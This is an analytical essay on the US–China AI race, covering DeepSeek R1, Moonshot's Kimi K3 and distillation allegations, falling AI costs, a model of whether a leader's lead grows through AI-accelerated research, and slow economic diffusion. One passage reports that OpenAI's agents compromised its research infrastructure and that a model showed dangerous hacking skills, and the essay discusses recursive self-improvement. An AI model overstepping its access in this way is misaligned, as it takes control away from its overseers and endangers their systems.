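In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries many answers and the training program reinforces the ones that earn a reward. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked whether the final result was right. If answer *i* earned reward *rᵢ*, the program gave it the score

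*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Each right answer scores higher when fewer are right, so training reinforces rare successes on hard questions most strongly.

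DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, without anyone having to write out worked solutions. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added thousands of sample conversations and further rounds of training. The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same competition.

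*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, rates R1's reasoning as equal to o1's at a much lower training cost. Amodei, a competitor with little reason to flatter DeepSeek, agreed that the two models had similar results. But R1 matched o1 mainly in mathematics, competition programming and similar tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek conceded that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and was not much better than V3 at software engineering. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work.

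DeepSeek's V3 may also have learned from OpenAI's models through its training data, which came from the web. DeepSeek found that some of the pages contained many answers written by those models. It wrote that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly, but that DeepSeek had not added such answers on purpose. No access rule could have stopped this, because OpenAI can close a suspicious account but cannot remove what its customers have already posted.

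### January 2025: the panic and the reply

DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store in the last week of January, and US markets fell, as NBC DFW reported. Nvidia's shares lost about 17 percent. Many investors feared that if a strong model needed so few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of them.

In Washington, the argument was about chip export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to get more out of limited hardware. V3's communication software fits that explanation. Other skeptics concluded more broadly that no country could hold a lead in AI for long.

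Amodei published his reply the same week. He had an interest in the answer, since he had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier and his company competes with DeepSeek, but his main argument is arithmetic that anyone can check. He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about fourfold a year. American companies had trained models such as his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet most of a year before V3, so a model of the same quality should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was also somewhat worse, which accounts for perhaps another factor of two in training cost. Together, these factors would make a model like V3 about eight times cheaper to train without any breakthrough.

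He gave Sonnet's training cost only as a few tens of millions of dollars. If it was $30 million, the trend implies $3.75 million for V3, less than DeepSeek reported. V3 would be exactly on trend if Sonnet had cost about $45 million. These results depend heavily on the guess of fourfold a year. In 2020 Amodei's team had estimated 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone. At that rate the expected cost would be about $9 million, and V3 would be ahead of the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a faster rate, which would put V3 behind the trend. It reports a median fall of about tenfold a year in the compute needed for a given capability, though the individual results run from twofold to 400-fold and the paper calls the method unreliable. On balance, V3 was probably close to the trend.

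This is a better reply to the investors than to the skeptics. If the cost of any given capability falls fourfold a year for everybody, a follower will soon be able to afford whatever the leader has today, as the skeptics said. Amodei replied that the leader will keep advancing, because smarter models are worth so much more that companies put every saving into training them, at the same or a higher cost. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027. He argued that the world would be bipolar if China could get millions of chips, and that otherwise the United States and its allies would be alone at the top, at least for a time, and might make their lead last.

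He also conceded that V3 was geopolitically significant, because it was the first time a Chinese company had been the one to demonstrate the expected fall in cost. As for R1, he thought several companies could match o1 only because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and still cheap. He predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as companies spent more on it.

### Kimi K3, eighteen months later

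On July 17, 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reported that it had 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had shrunk to "a matter of weeks" (Shen, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). However, K3 soon placed much further behind in tests of hacking skill.

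K3 counts against Amodei's prediction about reasoning models, because Moonshot, a Chinese company, could still build one close to the frontier eighteen months after R1, when far more money was going into reinforcement learning. But K3 also supports his view of chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

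The shortage helps explain why Moonshot promised to release K3's weights. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that open weights let a company use computing capacity that others have built, since hosting firms around the world can run the model for their own customers. Moonshot gains users and influence this way and can still sell subscriptions and access, but it doesn't gain chips for training its next model. A state that wants to run millions of AI workers itself would still need its own data centers, because the foreign ones would be serving foreign customers.

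On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models, which switched between access methods to avoid detection. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a heist. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the United States could sanction Chinese developers if proof of copying emerged.

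Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers who rejected the charge pointed to K3's technical innovations and argued that distillation isn't theft of intellectual property, because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Shen also reported that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15.

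The timing argument is weaker than it sounds. Fable 5 first became public on June 9, and Reuters reported that the US government withdrew it over security concerns about a month before K3's launch, so July 1 was probably the date it returned. Moonshot therefore had 36 days from the first release. That is too short to train such a large model from scratch, since V3's main training alone took 54 days. But a developer can add distilled answers in the final stage, which for V3 took 5,000 GPU hours, or about two and a half hours on the whole cluster. K3's final stage was surely much longer, but it could have fit into a few weeks.

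The charge is therefore possible but unproven. The best evidence would be Anthropic account records showing large numbers of linked accounts used to ask the kinds of questions that make good training data. Whether Moonshot depended on Fable matters for policy, because if it did, Anthropic could slow the next Kimi by holding back its models. Otherwise, holding them back would cost Anthropic the sales and gain little. The copyright point also leaves American companies relying mainly on their terms of service, which are hard to enforce against a company in Beijing that can keep changing accounts.

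The administration also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan 2026, *White House*). If the accusation is true, K3 is evidence that banned chips get past the controls, but little evidence of whether a company without advanced chips could have built it.

Cloutier and colleagues see a cycle in which a leading laboratory finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, and then the others work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open models took half as long in each era as in the previous one to match the first closed model. Three eras allow only two such comparisons, and the researchers chose different models and benchmarks for each, so the halving may not continue. The cycle itself is easier to believe because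 it fits o1 and R1. It implies that a leader must keep starting new eras to stay ahead, because others catch up in the old ones.

### What falling prices do to a follower's bill

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, Roodman and Bye estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

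The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors arrive.

Suppose a government wants to give its analysts an AI model of a certain quality, and running it for them would cost $100 million on the day the leader first reaches that quality. If the cost falls at the average rate, the bill after *t* years is $100 million / 13*ᵗ*. The table also shows the bill if the rate starts at 75-fold a year and slows steadily to 4.7-fold over two years. The last column covers training costs instead, and applies Amodei's guess of a fourfold fall each year to a model that cost $100 million to train.

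| Wait | Running cost, steady 13-fold | Running cost, fast then slower | Training cost, fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 6 months | $28 million | $14 million | $50 million |
| 12 months | $7.7 million | $2.7 million | $25 million |
| 24 months | $0.6 million | $0.3 million | $6.3 million |

The 13-fold figure does not apply to training, though it is often used that way. The last column is the relevant one for a follower that wants to build its own model. After two years, that follower still pays about ten times as much as one would estimate from the first running-cost column.

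Running costs may also fall more slowly than Epoch AI's figure implies. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted index from 21,024 posted model prices. By that measure, prices only halved each year, which would leave the government paying about $23 million after two years. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens to reason. Zhu's index tracks prices across the market, while Epoch AI looks for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is closer to what a careful buyer would do. But a cheap model may score well partly because it was trained on similar questions. When Zhu excluded benchmarks with signs of this problem, the estimated rate changed by two-thirds. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates of the price decline, which range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test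 and the level of performance.

All these figures are for a level of performance that somebody has already reached, and the leader gets the same savings. If a follower can offer last year's quality at a thirteenth of last year's price, the leader may be able to do so too. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because frontier models also become cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

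The same reasoning shows how far behind a smaller budget leaves a follower. Suppose that the leader spends $100 million a year on training, the follower spends $25 million, both know the same methods, and costs fall fourfold a year. The follower can always afford what the leader trained 12 months earlier, and never what the leader is training now. In general, if the leader's budget is *B* times the follower's and costs fall by a factor of *g* a year, the lag in years is

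*L* = ln *B* / ln *g*.

If costs fell tenfold a year, the same follower would be about seven months behind. If costs fell fourfold a year and the leader doubled its budget, the lag would eventually grow to 18 months. The leader's secret methods lengthen the lag, while distillation and stolen research shorten it.

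## When a lead would grow instead of shrink

The budget formula gives a fixed lag because it assumes that costs fall equally fast for the leader and the follower. That assumption fails if the leader's better models speed up its own research. Yudkowsky described this feedback loop in 2008, when there was nothing to measure, but AI companies now publish figures on it.

This possibility is a serious problem for the skeptics. Earlier leads in AI disappeared while people did nearly all the research, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if AI did much of it. But followers keep copying while the loop runs, and a lead grows without limit only if the loop adds to it faster than copying reduces it.

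### Feedback against copying

A small equation shows how the two combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *G* be the gap between leader and follower, in months of progress at the pace of 2024–25. (Calendar months would not work here, because a lag counted on the calendar can't grow by more than 12 months a year even if the follower stands still.) The gap changes at the rate

d*G*/d*t* = *a* + (*b* − *c*)*G*.

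The leader gains *a* months a year from extra resources, such as more chips and staff. For every month it is already ahead, it gains another *b* months a year from AI feedback, and the follower recovers *c* months a year by copying.

In this example, *a* is 8 months a year and *c* is 2 a year. Without feedback, a follower that is four months behind recovers 2 × 4 = 8 months a year, which matches the leader's gain, so the gap stays at four months. A wider gap shrinks toward four months, and a narrower one grows toward it. With feedback, the gap settles at *a*/(*c* − *b*) as long as *b* is smaller than *c*. If *b* is 2 or more, the gap keeps growing. The table starts each case from a gap of four months.

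| Feedback *b* | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 2 years | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8 months |
| 1.9 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 80 months |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | Nowhere |
| 3 | 24.6 | 80.7 | Nowhere |

Feedback widens the final gap much more when it is nearly as strong as copying than when it is weak. Raising *b* from 0 to 1 adds four months to the final gap, and raising it from 1 to 1.9 adds another 72. After one year, the gaps for *b* = 1.9 and *b* = 2 differ by less than a month, although the first eventually stops growing and the second never does. A year of widening therefore can't settle whether the widening is permanent.

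Skeptics often point out that followers have stayed within months of the frontier for years. In the model, a steady gap means that *b* was smaller than *c*, but not by how much. The first example has a four-month gap with *b* = 0, and *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5 produce the same gap. If *b* then rises by 0.4, the gap settles at five months in the first case and 20 months in the second. Two followers with the same record can therefore be at very different distances from the point where the gap would keep growing.

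Such a rise in *b* might not show up in a published lag, because the lag is measured in calendar time. If *b* rises from 0 to 1 and the leader's pace doubles, *G* grows to eight months of progress at the old pace, but the lag stays at four calendar months.

In practice, *b* and *c* would change over time. Followers can raise *c* by using AI agents to reproduce published methods, and leaders can lower it by publishing less.

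### Simulating an economic lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) asks the same question about national income, with a larger model. A leader and a follower compete in AI capabilities, in the use of AI across the economy and in computing infrastructure. Three loops can make the lead compound:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI progress.
- In a development flywheel, data from widespread use improve the models, which then spread further.
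- In a hardware moat, income from AI pays for more computing infrastructure, which brings in more income.

The hardware moat can work even when models spread fairly freely, because the richer side builds infrastructure faster than the other can respond. In the gap equation, *a* then grows with the lead. Something similar is visible among AI companies. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. The companies can spend much of that revenue on compute.

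The study ran 4,000 combinations of parameters and counted an advantage as decisive when the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the two were still diverging. Between 40 and 60 percent of the runs produced a decisive advantage, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how capital adjusted. Of those, 96 percent involved self-reinforcing progress at the frontier. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs produced a decisive advantage through accumulation alone, nearly all through the hardware moat. The median time to a decisive advantage was about 10 years for an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years for accumulation. The fastest intelligence explosion took about three years.

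The 40 to 60 percent share depends on the ranges from which the parameters are drawn, so it is a mistake to quote it as the chance of a decisive advantage. In the gap equation with *c* = 2, half the gaps grow without limit if *b* is drawn evenly between 0 and 4, but only a fifth do if it is drawn evenly between 0 and 2.5. The study describes its results as structural dynamics, not calibrated forecasts.

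A hundredfold income gap is also an extreme outcome. If two countries started with equal incomes, the leader's income would have to grow by 58 percent a year relative to the follower's to open that gap in ten years. No large economy has outgrown another at that rate for a decade, so the runs that reach the threshold assume that AI raises output much faster than earlier technologies did.

The study simulated two responses by the follower, which began only once the income gap had become apparent. "Full stack denial" slows the leader's frontier progress and limits its capacity to scale up. "Ecosystem containment" limits the spread of the leader's AI, which weakens the self-reinforcing cycle of its development. For both, a weak early response did better than a strong late one, and a policy that works at a twofold income gap may fail at a fivefold or tenfold gap. Denial that began at a fivefold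 gap prevented a decisive outcome in over 90 percent of the accumulation cases but in only 12 percent of the intelligence explosions.

Timing matters because a larger gap grows faster. In the gap equation with *b* = 3, a gap of *G* months grows by 8 + *G* months a year. A response that sets the leader back 15 months a year shrinks any gap below seven months, but a 40-month gap still grows by 33 months a year.

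The model has large limits as a guide to power. It has only two blocs, so the follower has no allies and no third country can sell to both sides. It tracks income and leaves out military force, although a state with a hundredth of its rival's income could still have nuclear weapons. It also gives the follower a tool that the leader mostly holds today, since the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips.

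### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best public evidence on *b* comes from Anthropic. Staff from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

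Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI feedback. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Reasoning models may account for part of the doubling, but probably not for most of it. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures had sped up relative to a straight trend from 2023, apparently because reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others. But METR's baseline runs to October 2025, and only its first six months came before reasoning models, so it already includes a year of them.

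When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration comes from correcting them.

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster methods must improve. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If methods supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times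 as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people, and experiments need compute. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to

√(labor × compute),

so with compute unchanged, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Later improvements are also harder to find than earlier ones. Cotra therefore puts the necessary speed-up of researchers at about tenfold, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

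A skeptic can argue from this calculation that much of the feedback is lost, since progress only doubles when researchers work ten times as fast. Cotra instead concludes that the speed-up may compound, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, and compute for experiments is an obvious candidate for a bottleneck if researchers must work ten times as fast to double progress.

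The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI figures on how often agents completed delegated tasks without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the rise may reflect better task choices.

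If agents instantly finished 46 percent of a researcher's work alone and didn't help with the rest, the researcher would get through it all only 1/(1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.9 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require agents to also save a great deal of time on tasks where people still intervene, which is possible. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, and agents spent very little of their output on high-level planning. The company expects the least automatable tasks to become the main constraint as agents take over the rest, and compute to matter more as other constraints ease.

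People still come up with most of the ideas, but that may soon change. For its study, OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and its researchers credited them to humans. They said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the first and largest stage of training the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google DeepMind is the main counterexample. In October 2026 it reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The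 News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true. If improvements keep getting harder to find, AI could supply much of a laboratory's progress while the pace stays the same, because the pace would have fallen without it. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements. It suggests that a laboratory can use AI heavily for years before its models improve any faster.

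METR's estimate gives a rough value of *b*. If AI raised Anthropic's pace from 12 to 24 months of progress a year, measured at the old pace, while its models improved by 24 months' worth, then each month of improvement added half a month a year to the pace. A follower whose models are *G* months worse would lose *G*/2 months a year, so *b* would be 0.5. If the whole speed-up came with the latest 12 months' worth of improvement, *b* would be 1, and it would reach 2 only if the speed-up came with the latest six.

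The middle value best fits another figure that The Rundown AI reports. By Anthropic's count, which relies partly on Claude's own ratings, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. At the doubled pace, those six months would have brought 12 months' worth of improvement. With *a* = 8, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, the gap is eight months, twice as wide as without feedback but still limited.

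This estimate could be too high or too low. It credits the whole speed-up to AI, and it assumes that the follower does research only with its own models. A Chinese laboratory that can pay for a leading American model gets part of the leader's speed-up, which lowers *b*. But the leader's staff may be using better models than it sells. Running agents is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 such researchers would use $600 million worth in a year of 250 working days. A follower with equally good models but fewer chips would get less research from them.

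Leaders also sometimes switch off part of the loop. In July, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it found preliminary evidence that Astra had dangerous hacking skills and restricted where researchers could run it. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training work that OpenAI analyzed. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, so the controls redirected the work more than they stopped it.

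Feedback has probably become significant at Anthropic and perhaps at OpenAI, but it has probably not overtaken copying. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took only 64 days to match Claude Fable 5.1 on a public index, even though Anthropic's pace had apparently doubled over the previous year.

### Signs that feedback is winning

How quickly a follower recovers is one of the few signs outsiders can check. When a leader jumps ahead, half of the extra gap disappears in ln 2/(*c* − *b*) years. With *c* = 2, that is about four months without feedback, eight months with *b* = 1 and seven years with *b* = 1.9. If feedback were becoming nearly as strong as copying, each new jump by the leader would take longer to fade than the one before.

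| Sign that *b* is overtaking *c* | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Followers take longer to recover after each jump by the leader | Not visible on public indexes |
| The gap widens on a fixed scale of capability, with unreleased models included | Disputed for public models; unknown for unreleased ones |
| The leader speeds up without faster growth in compute, and followers don't | The first half holds for Anthropic; the figures cover no Chinese company |
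| Agents choose what to research as well as carrying it out | Rare, with early examples at OpenAI |
| Leaders keep their best models and methods to themselves for longer | Partly; Anthropic withheld evidence that could help rivals |

One sign alone proves little, because a slower recovery could also mean the leader had become better at blocking distillation, and a wider gap could come from a larger budget. Several signs together, over more than one generation of models, would be much harder to explain away.

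Outsiders would probably see these signs late. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models give an incomplete picture. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that the company made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who saw only the public releases could still argue for that view. Even specialists had expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

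Companies also describe their own acceleration cautiously. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that conclusion on November 5, 113 days later. The public therefore learned about the speed-up after a longer delay than the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese company's model, trailed the frontier in December.

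Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. When good models solve nearly everything on a benchmark, a faster leader no longer scores much higher than a slower one.

Secrecy adds to the delay and also affects the outcome. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. If such redaction works as intended, it lowers *c*. A leader whose feedback was growing would have more and more reason to hide it, so *b* could rise while *c* fell, with less and less public evidence of either. A rival government that waited for proof would then respond late, when its chance of success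 is lowest in the simulations.

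## How quickly economies turn AI into growth and power

Even if AI feedback let one country's laboratories pull far ahead, the country would grow richer only as its firms, offices and hospitals used the new models. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, is usually slow for general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, which many industries can use but which pay off fully only after those industries change how they work. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has based a theory of how great powers rise on this slow diffusion. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on his work to argue that AI will change economies gradually, however fast the models improve.

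### Ordinary engineers and great powers

Many scholars think a rising power overtakes its rivals by dominating a leading sector, a new industry such as chemicals or electronics, and profiting from its near-monopoly. Ding argued in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a state rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, whoever invented it. That takes many people with middling technical skills. Ding wrote in the book that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most," a line quoted in The New Bazaar's podcast interview with him, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024).

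Britain led the First Industrial Revolution, although France also produced many of the major breakthroughs. Ding thinks Britain led because more of its people understood applied mechanics, which mechanics' institutes taught in evening lectures. IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that even in Britain, steam raised productivity only after 1830, although James Watt had patented his engine in 1769. Crafts's explanation is that until then the industries using steam were too small a part of the economy.

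In the Second Industrial Revolution, from 1870 to 1913, Germany led in chemistry, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. The United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through its factories, and it was the United States that overtook Britain.

The third case, Japan, tests the theory best because the two explanations predict different results. By the 1980s Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics. Japan's productivity had risen from about 30 percent of the American level to within 5 percent of it. If leading sectors determined which economy pulled ahead, Japan should have overtaken the United States. But computers spread less widely through Japan's economy, especially in services, and in the 1990s the United States had the productivity boom. Ding attributes some of the difference to universities, which set their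 own courses in the United States, while Japan's education ministry tried to direct software engineering centrally.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, contains a simpler explanation of the Japanese case. The reviewer David Kang argues that Japan could never have caught up because it had far fewer people. Ding replies that Japan's output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American figure in the early 1990s, and that its total output reached 71 percent. These two figures can't both use the same prices. By Ding's account, Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85 percent per person gives a total of only about 43 percent. The 71 percent probably reflects a strong yen. Kang is right about total output, since Japan would have needed twice America's output per person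 to draw level. But Ding's theory explains why American productivity pulled away again in the 1990s, which Kang's objection doesn't.

Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask a harder question, which is how anyone could identify a good system of technical training before seeing which country succeeded. Ding concedes that he does not specify what makes one effective. The successful systems have ranged from night lectures to computer science degrees, and their only common feature was that they gave more people engineering skills. The theory therefore explains past contests better than it predicts the next one.

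In his testimony to the US Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding 2023), Ding said the theory concerned economic growth and had less bearing on prestige, control of supply chains and military power. A state could use AI to break into a rival's networks long before AI did much for its own economy. Slow diffusion is therefore only weak evidence against dominance by routes other than growth, though it is evidence against dominance through growth.

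### Does China spread technology badly?

Ding told the senators that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning it was much better at inventing technology than at spreading it. To show this, he sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries, into measures of innovation, such as research spending by the top three firms, and measures of diffusion, such as links between businesses and universities. China's average rank for innovation was 13.8, close to the American 11.9, but its average rank for diffusion was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States.

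The United States also has a diffusion deficit by this measure. Its average rank is 15 places worse for diffusion than for innovation, compared with 33 places worse for China. Average ranks don't show how large the differences are, since two countries ten places apart may be nearly equal. Ding's other figures are more concrete. In 2018, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese share. Only 29 Chinese universities employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones.

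Kang points out that, according to Ding's own book, 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from using labor and capital more productively rather than adding more of them. A country with a lasting deficit in absorbing technology would have struggled to do that for three decades, though moving workers from farms to factories also raises productivity.

Most of the indicators date from 2017 to 2021, and judgments in this field can go out of date quickly. In his testimony, Ding repeated a claim from an article he had co-written that Chinese language models were "years, not months" behind. Sixteen months later DeepSeek released R1, and the gap was plainly a matter of months. That mistake was about invention and does not undermine his theory, but it is a reason not to treat his diffusion figures as a description of China in 2026. Graylin, for one, thinks China is now concentrating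 on practical uses. To settle the matter, one would need to know what share of working hours in each country involves AI and how much more people produce in those hours, which cloud subscriptions and university rankings indicate only very indirectly.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but did so through people and institutions. They divide the process into four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk about the essay, gives an example of each:

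1. Researchers develop a method or capability, such as large language models.
2. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Early adopters learn to use the products, for instance to make simple apps.
4. People, organizations and laws adapt, which in this example could lead to software tailored to each user.

Faster AI research speeds up only the first stage. Suppose the stages take two, two, four and eight years, one after another. If research became instantaneous, the whole process would take 14 years instead of 16. In practice the stages overlap, and a much better model may shorten the later ones. Critics disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor on this point.

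OpenAI's reasoning models show the gap between the first two stages. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that picked the model automatically, which removed the obstacle of having to choose from a menu. Obstacles in the fourth stage take longer to remove. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, though its drawbacks are obvious.

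Factory electrification is the standard example of slow adaptation. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. According to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of research by the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. The share reached half about 40 years after the electrical age began. Productivity growth then sped up markedly in the 1920s.

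The 40 years that factories took to electrify are a poor forecast for AI. Factory owners had to wait for power stations and buy new machinery, whereas office workers can use a new model the day it comes out, on computers they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor now accept part of this point. They had attributed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but later decided they had been wrong because instant access has removed a real delay. They think this makes diffusion only slightly faster, since reorganizing work was always the slow part.

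### What they defend in 2026, and what has aged badly

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan defended the slow-diffusion argument in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about the economy. Thompson observed that US growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

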